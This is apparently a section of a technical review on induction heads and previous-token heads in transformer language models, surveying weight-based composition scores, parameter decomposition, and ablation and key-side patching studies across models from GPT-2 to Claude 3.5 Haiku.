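Every score so far treats a head as one unit. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, instead split each weight matrix into many small parts, each of which reads one direction and writes one. They train the parts so that, on any given input, the model needs only a few of them and still works when any of the others are removed, even in combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible. They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

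One attention layer of this model has a clear previous-token head, which gives about 60% of its attention to the preceding token. Several other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens. The decomposition attributes this behaviour to one part of the query matrix and one part of the key matrix, both of which span several heads and are active on nearly every token. The two parts interact most strongly at short distances. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had it, while removing other query parts made little difference.

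The heads seem to move different information from those recent tokens, because the directions they read overlap about as much as chance would predict, or slightly less. An induction head that depends on the full identity of the previous token may therefore have to combine the output of several heads. Scoring one pair of heads, or patching one head at a time, would then show only part of the connection. Bushnaq and colleagues traced how the model finds the previous token but not which later heads read the result, so this is still a prediction for induction heads. They mention earlier work that used a similar method to identify induction heads in a toy transformer.

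Their model uses rotary position encodings, which rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on the distance between them. The QK circuit is then a different matrix for each distance τ:

W_QK,τ = W_Q^T R_τ W_K

where R_τ is the rotation. A composition score that uses W_Q^T W_K describes only a distance of zero. The projection kernel avoids this problem for keys, because the rotation doesn't change which directions of the stream W_K reads. But it also can't show at what distance the head would use them. Bushnaq and colleagues include the rotation in their own measure of how strongly two parts interact. To tell whether an interaction raises or lowers attention, they still needed one fact from running the model, the average sign of each part's activation.

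### Agreement with patching in larger models

In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) compare a key-side composition score with patching in models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They studied heads that copy an answer option in multiple-choice questions, not induction heads. For each head, they found the single key direction that best accounts for its attention and measured how closely the output of earlier heads aligns with that direction.

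They did not ignore the layers in between. They multiplied each earlier head's OV matrix by an averaged Jacobian, a matrix that estimates how small changes to the stream pass through the intervening MLPs, attention layers and layer norms. If B is the result and u the key direction, with length one, the score is

||u^T B|| / ||B||_F

Its square is the fraction of the transported output that lies along the key direction.

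In all four models, the highest scores were generally several layers before the copying head, and the layers immediately before it scored lower. Patching whole attention layers had its largest effects in the same broad regions. This agreement is only at the level of layers, so it doesn't show that the highest-scoring heads are the ones that matter. The score also isn't based on weights alone, because both the key direction and the Jacobian came from running the models on text.

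### What a weight score can predict

A weight score can show which earlier heads are able to pass information to an induction head, and whether it would arrive through the induction head's keys or its queries. This can greatly reduce the amount of patching needed. The top 3% of GPT-2 small's key connections is 285 of 9,504 pairs, few enough to test one by one and in groups. The kernel is better for choosing which pairs to test because it picks out previous-token heads more clearly and barely changes with preprocessing. A low score should not rule out a pair that is suspected for another reason, because the signal could travel through an MLP or a third head.

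Weights alone can't show whether two heads communicate on a given text. The score between heads 4.11 and 5.5 is the same for "cat sat on cat" and "cat sat on dog", although only the first text contains a repeat for an induction head to match. An earlier head's output also depends on where it attends, which can vary between texts.

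## What is known in models with billions of parameters

There is strong evidence that large language models contain heads that behave like induction heads, and fairly good evidence that these heads depend on previous-token heads. The evidence that they do so through their keys is weaker, because few experiments at this scale have altered an induction head's keys while leaving its queries unchanged.

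Olsson and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the induction heads in the models they studied match mainly through K-composition, with a smaller role for Q-composition. Their largest model had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, but the weight analysis behind this statement came from small attention-only models like the one Elhage and colleagues described in 2021. Olsson and colleagues wrote that fully reverse engineering the more complex heads of large models with MLPs was "beyond us", and they had no ablations for their full-scale models.

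### Heads that pass the induction tests

Olsson and colleagues gave scores for three heads of the 13-billion-parameter model.

| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

All three heads find the right position in repeated random text, and two of them also perform more abstract tasks. When the model processes a sentence that appeared earlier in another language, the translation head attends to the words in the earlier version that correspond in meaning to what comes next. Its low copying score makes it a weak example of an induction head. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers have to process its output further.

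One test of the pattern-matching head used lines such as "April frog: 0", where the number stands for one of four combinations (a month or a colour, followed by an animal or a fruit). From the colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on the correct earlier positions, compared with about 25% if it had spread its attention evenly over all earlier labels.

*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) removed 100 induction heads from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. It measured how likely each model was to output the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. This probability dropped substantially in five of the eight versions and was already low in the other three before the heads were removed. Removing random heads raised the probability in every version except base Gemma.

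*Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* did the same with two models of 70 billion parameters and measured their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Intact | 250 induction heads removed | 250 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 59% | 1% | 50% |
| Llama-3-70B | 89% | 51% | 87% |

The 250 heads are about 5% of the 5,120 in each model. Llama-3-70B still scored 86% with 150 of them removed, so it can do without many of them. The paper suggests that the models need these heads to copy intermediate results from one step of a solution to the next. Its results show that heads with induction behaviour matter a great deal, but they don't show how those heads find their match.

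*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found that the simplest kind of induction accounts for less than 2% of Mistral-7B's attention on prose. A position that follows a two-token match draws more than twice as much attention as one that follows a one-token match, and a position that follows a three-token match draws even more. These figures compare each position with others at a similar distance, so they don't just reflect a preference for recent text. They suggest that matching in Mistral-7B resembles matching in Redwood's two-layer model, where a three-token window explained more than a single token did.

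### What the abstract heads match on

Olsson and colleagues proposed that, unlike simple induction heads, the abstract heads use QK terms more complex than a match on the previous token, and that they match and copy linguistic features instead of exact tokens.

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, support most of this with examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model of unpublished size. They split the residual stream into features, which are directions that tend to correspond to recognisable properties of the text. A head's attention score is then a sum over pairs of features, one from the query position and one from the key position.

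One induction head in this model matches rhymes. In a poem where one line ends in "dream" and a later one in "gleam", the head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The largest contribution to the attention score comes from a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break as a literal induction head would, so only the matching is abstract. Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words across languages, antonyms, kinship terms and the first items of two lists.

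The rhyme example implies some K-composition. A line break has no sound, so an earlier attention head must have brought information about "dream" to that position. Luger and colleagues didn't trace that earlier head, but they traced a similar link into a head that does not perform induction. This non-induction head attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word, "a". An earlier head had attended from this "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written features about Zambia at the position of the "a". The later head's keys use those features. A key can therefore contain information that nobody would guess from the token or its neighbours, which makes it harder to choose a counterfactual that changes only the matched information.

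It is also unclear whether the same heads perform literal and abstract induction. They do in the examples from the 13-billion-parameter model. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) instead distinguishes heads that copy tokens from heads that copy concepts, and reports the effects of removing each kind from four models. In Llama-2-7B, removing the token heads left performance on synonyms unchanged. In Pythia-6.9B, removing them also damaged performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms. The paper suggests that the two kinds may be partly fused in Pythia because it was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models. A patching result for one kind of head in one model may therefore not hold for the other kind, or for another model.

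### Dependence on previous-token heads

The broadest evidence comes from *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, which studied eight open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Falcon, OLMo and Gemma. It edited the previous-token heads' OV circuits and left their QK circuits unchanged. Swapping OV circuits among the previous-token heads only mildly changed the models' ability to continue a repeated random sequence, but replacing them with OV circuits from random other heads sharply reduced that ability.

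Both edits replace the same kind of matrix in the same heads, so general disruption can't easily explain the difference in their effects. Previous-token heads largely share a particular format for what they write, and copying depends on that format. The induction heads' QK circuits were interchangeable in the same way. However, what a previous-token head writes can enter a later head's query as well as its key, so this experiment doesn't distinguish effects through the query from effects through the key.

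*Spectral Probe-Circuits* removed previous-token heads outright in three models with about one billion active parameters. Besides the results for Pythia 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, it reports that accuracy in OLMo 1B fell from 1.00% to zero. Several details make these results less convincing than they look:

- The intact models solve the task only 1% to 5% of the time, so there is little accuracy to lose.
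- Random removals can have large effects. In a related test on Pythia 1B, one random set of heads raised accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05%, and eight further sets gave anything from 0.65% to 28.30%.
- The random-head results listed beside the previous-token removals are identical to those listed for removing three or four induction heads. The paper seems to have reused them, in which case they are not a matched control for removing eight or nine heads.
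- In OLMo 1B and OLMoE, some heads belong to both the previous-token set and the induction set, so the experiment removed some induction heads directly.

OLMo 1B's strongest previous-token head is in layer 11, after two of the model's three induction heads, so it can't feed those two. Pythia 1B is the clearest case because its previous-token heads and induction heads don't overlap, and its strongest previous-token head, 3.5, is in the layer just before induction head 4.4.

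Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, removed a single previous-token head and observed where a later induction head attended. Their sequences repeat a few blocks, each containing the same tokens in a different order, so a token can have several successors and the model must identify the current block. Some induction heads in the later layers of Qwen2.5 models learned to attend to the successor from the right kind of block. Induction heads in earlier layers attended to all successors alike.

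In Qwen2.5-1.5B, head 13.4 attends to the previous token, and head 14.3, in the next layer, is an induction head. With 13.4 removed, 14.3 still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost its preference for the right ones. Since 14.3 could still make the basic match without 13.4, other heads probably supply the immediately preceding token, while 13.4 contributes context from further back.

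That context may reach the induction head by two paths. Suppose a text contains "red cat sat" and "black cat ran" and ends with "red cat". For the induction head to attend more to "sat" than to "ran", "red" must be in both its query at the last "cat" and its key at "sat". Head 13.4 can write "red" into the last "cat" directly. It can also copy "red" into "sat" from the first "cat", where an earlier head put it. Removing 13.4 cuts both paths, so the result doesn't show whether the query or the key lost the information.

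Saanum and colleagues then removed a larger group of heads, chosen because a simple classifier could tell from their output whether two successive blocks were of the same type. Prediction accuracy and the induction heads' attention to the right successors both fell sharply. Removing the same number of heads that carried less of this information reduced accuracy much less. The researchers report signs of the same circuit in four other models, including Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B.

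Another experiment, relevant whatever the model's size, added previous-token information instead of removing it. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) took a partly trained model whose layer 4 contained previous-token heads and patched that layer's output into the untrained version of the same model. The highest prefix-matching score among the later heads, which were still random, rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded were also among the top five prefix-matching heads at the end of training. The effect is small, but it suggests that some heads start out slightly better able to use previous-token information.

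### Interventions on the key side

Two of the studies above have counterparts that change only what the keys read. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* did this by editing weights. It stacked the QK matrices of the induction heads and found the directions that their keys read most strongly. If the columns of a matrix V are these directions, at right angles and of length one, the edit is

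W_QK → W_QK (I − VV^T)

The score from position i to position j then becomes

x_i^T W_QK (I − VV^T) x_j

The query position i contributes as before, while the key position j loses its components in the chosen directions. These directions made up one twentieth of the stream's dimensions, or about 205 of 4,096 in Llama-2-7B. Removing them from the keys greatly reduced the models' accuracy at continuing a repeated sequence. Removing all the other directions instead reduced it only slightly.

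Comparing the weights showed that the previous-token heads write mostly into the same directions. Pairs of previous-token and induction heads, unlike random pairs, also had large diagonal entries in the K-composition product W_QK W_OV. These results are good evidence that a small part of the residual stream carries the information the keys need for copying, and that previous-token heads write there.

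The experiment is still less specific than a path patch. It edited a quarter of all the heads in each model, so edits to heads other than induction heads may have caused some of the damage. It also removed everything written in those directions by any component, including MLPs and other attention heads. Because the directions came from the induction heads' own QK matrices, removing them was likely to harm induction regardless of which component had written the information. The evidence for a link to previous-token heads therefore comes from the comparison of weights.

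Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, intervened on a single prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". They found that the attention scores of the heads that carry "Sally" to the second "Aunt" combine a general search for names with a search for the name of an aunt or uncle. They then scaled down the feature "name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sally", but only in the input to these heads' keys. After this change, the model predicted generic names for an aunt instead of "Sally".

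This intervention leaves the queries unchanged and the value at "Sally" available for copying, so it is direct evidence that the match depends on information in the key. The study also traced how that information could reach the key. A small set of heads connects "Aunt" features at the first "Aunt" to features at "Sally" that mean "the last token was Aunt". These look like previous-token heads, but the study didn't patch their output into the keys. It removed the feature "name of an aunt or uncle", which an MLP could have built from several sources.

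The earlier heads may not be previous-token heads in the usual sense either. A previous-token head normally attends to the token one position back, whatever the tokens are, but these heads' attention scores come mostly from first-name features in the query and features for a title before a name in the key. Kamath and colleagues left positional information out of this analysis, though they expect it to matter when a text contains several titles and names.

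In a version of the prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue" that ends after the second "Aunt Mary", they found two matches operating at the same time. One pairs "Mary" in the query with "the token after Mary" in the key, which is the standard key route. The other pairs the feature "name of an aunt or uncle" in the query with the same feature in the key. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contributed little. If the two contributions add up, removing one could have little effect on the attention while the other remains.

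### What makes the test harder at scale

Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads have their own queries but share one set of keys. Llama-3-8B, for example, has 32 heads per layer and eight sets of keys, so overwriting a stored key changes the attention of four heads at once. A key-only path patch on one head must therefore change the key for that head alone, as the patch in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* does.

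Some models compute keys and values from one compressed vector. Patching that vector changes both where a head attends and what it copies, so a patch meant to change only the keys must come after the separate projection to keys. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) studied a model of this type with 192 heads. All five of its induction heads were in layer 12, while previous-token heads formed in layers 1 to 5. The paper hypothesizes that the shared vector concentrates induction heads in a single layer, but this is untested.

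Rotary encodings also complicate key patching because they rotate each key after the key projection, by an amount that depends on its position. If the counterfactual text is one token longer and the researcher saves the key after rotation, the patched key has the rotation for the wrong position. The change in attention then mixes the effect of the new content with that of the new position. Saving the key before rotation avoids this, as does using texts of equal length. Kamath and colleagues also point out that a rotary model's attention scores depend on positional information that isn't in the residual stream, so features of the stream can't fully explain the scores.

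The order of attention and MLP within each layer also affects which paths a patch's effect can take. In GPT-2, each layer's MLP receives the output of that layer's attention heads. In Pythia models, attention and MLP run in parallel from the same input, so code written for GPT-2 would send a previous-token head's output through the same layer's MLP, which never receives it in Pythia. The parallel design can also make a direct connection easier to isolate. No MLP lies between heads 3.5 and 4.4 in Pythia 1B, so a path patch between them with the other attention heads fixed would measure a direct connection, apart from layer norm.

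Words that span several tokens make the counterfactual harder to design. If "Dursley" ends in the token "ley", a previous-token head that writes only "ley" into the next position writes the same information for every name with that ending. The induction head also needs the earlier tokens, probably from other heads. Replacing only the last token would test part of the match, and replacing the name with a shorter one would shift every later position. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) avoided such shifts in their patching experiments by replacing each word with random words with the same total number of tokens.

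The most serious obstacle is that when one head is disabled, others can still do its job. *Induction Heads in Gemma 7B* (2024), a tutorial notebook for the Penzai software library, gives an example, though it is presented as exploratory. The notebook repeats a string of 20 random digits and disables heads by redirecting their attention to the start of the text. Copying failed when four particular induction heads were all disabled, and enabling any one of them restored it. Gradients in the intact model suggested that small changes to these heads hardly mattered, but once the heads were disabled, the estimated benefit of turning one back on was large.

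Kamath and colleagues saw similar compensation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where they had to alter the keys of roughly 3% to 10% of all heads to stop the model repeating "Sally". When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. Wang found that removing the five strongest induction heads did not abolish induction in any model tested. The models lost between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit they gained from repeated text, and the smallest loss was in GPT-2 large, which has just under a billion parameters.

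Removing more heads makes it harder to find a separate control. In Pythia-2.8B, Wang found induction concentrated in a group of 443 connected heads, out of 1,024 in the model. The group includes more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so those layers don't have enough other heads to form one. Wang's control shared 222 heads with the group, and removing the control heads destroyed 90.5% of the benefit.

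Previous-token heads are probably redundant in the same way, as they were in the small model that Singh and colleagues mapped. In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, an average of nine previous-token heads and seven induction heads per model passed the screening. That makes up to 63 links between them, and an induction head's key could draw on any of 511 combinations of the nine earlier heads. Patching one link at a time could easily show no effect. A better first test would be to patch all nine heads into the keys of all seven induction heads at once, then do the same for the queries.

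### Few-shot learning and the matching mechanism

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the fall in loss over a long text. Many later studies instead examine few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives several solved examples and a new one to complete. Bakalova and colleagues describe a dispute about which heads matter most for few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that function vector heads are more important than induction heads. A function vector head writes a representation of the task at the end of the prompt, and patching its output into another prompt can make the model perform that task.

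Either outcome is compatible with the key route, since a head can find its match that way and still contribute little to few-shot accuracy. But the dispute affects how researchers should test the mechanism. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* removed 50 induction heads from models that classified objects as sports, plants or animals after seeing examples. Accuracy hardly changed with the ordinary category names, but it fell significantly when they were replaced with arbitrary symbols, which the models could learn only from the prompt. A patch into an induction head's keys could therefore appear to have no effect on an ordinary few-shot task because the model has another way to find the answer.

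Some few-shot circuits resemble the key route on a larger scale. For text classification, Cho and colleagues (2025) proposed that each label's position first collects information about its example, and that the end of the prompt then attends to the labels whose examples resemble the new one and copies them. The first step resembles what a previous-token head does, and the second resembles what an induction head does.

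Bakalova and colleagues tested part of this idea in Gemma-2 2B on five other tasks, such as naming a country's capital. They replaced the information that one position could read from another and left the rest of the input unchanged. When the answers in the examples received information from the wrong questions, the model failed completely. The model therefore needs to carry information about the preceding words to each answer, as in the first step of the key route.

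The second step differed from induction because, at the end of the prompt, the model needed the earlier answers to identify the task, but not for the specific words they contained. Replacing those answers' contribution with that of other valid examples did not hurt performance, whereas an induction head would have copied the wrong word. A circuit that processed each example separately reached at least 85% of the model's full accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on capitalising words and naming capitals. With connections between the examples added, the circuits reached at least 90% on all five tasks when the prompt had ten examples, including in the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions.

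These patches replaced the keys and values together in every layer and head, but left the queries unchanged. When an answer lost access to its question, the cause could therefore have been heads attending to the wrong place or copying the wrong content.
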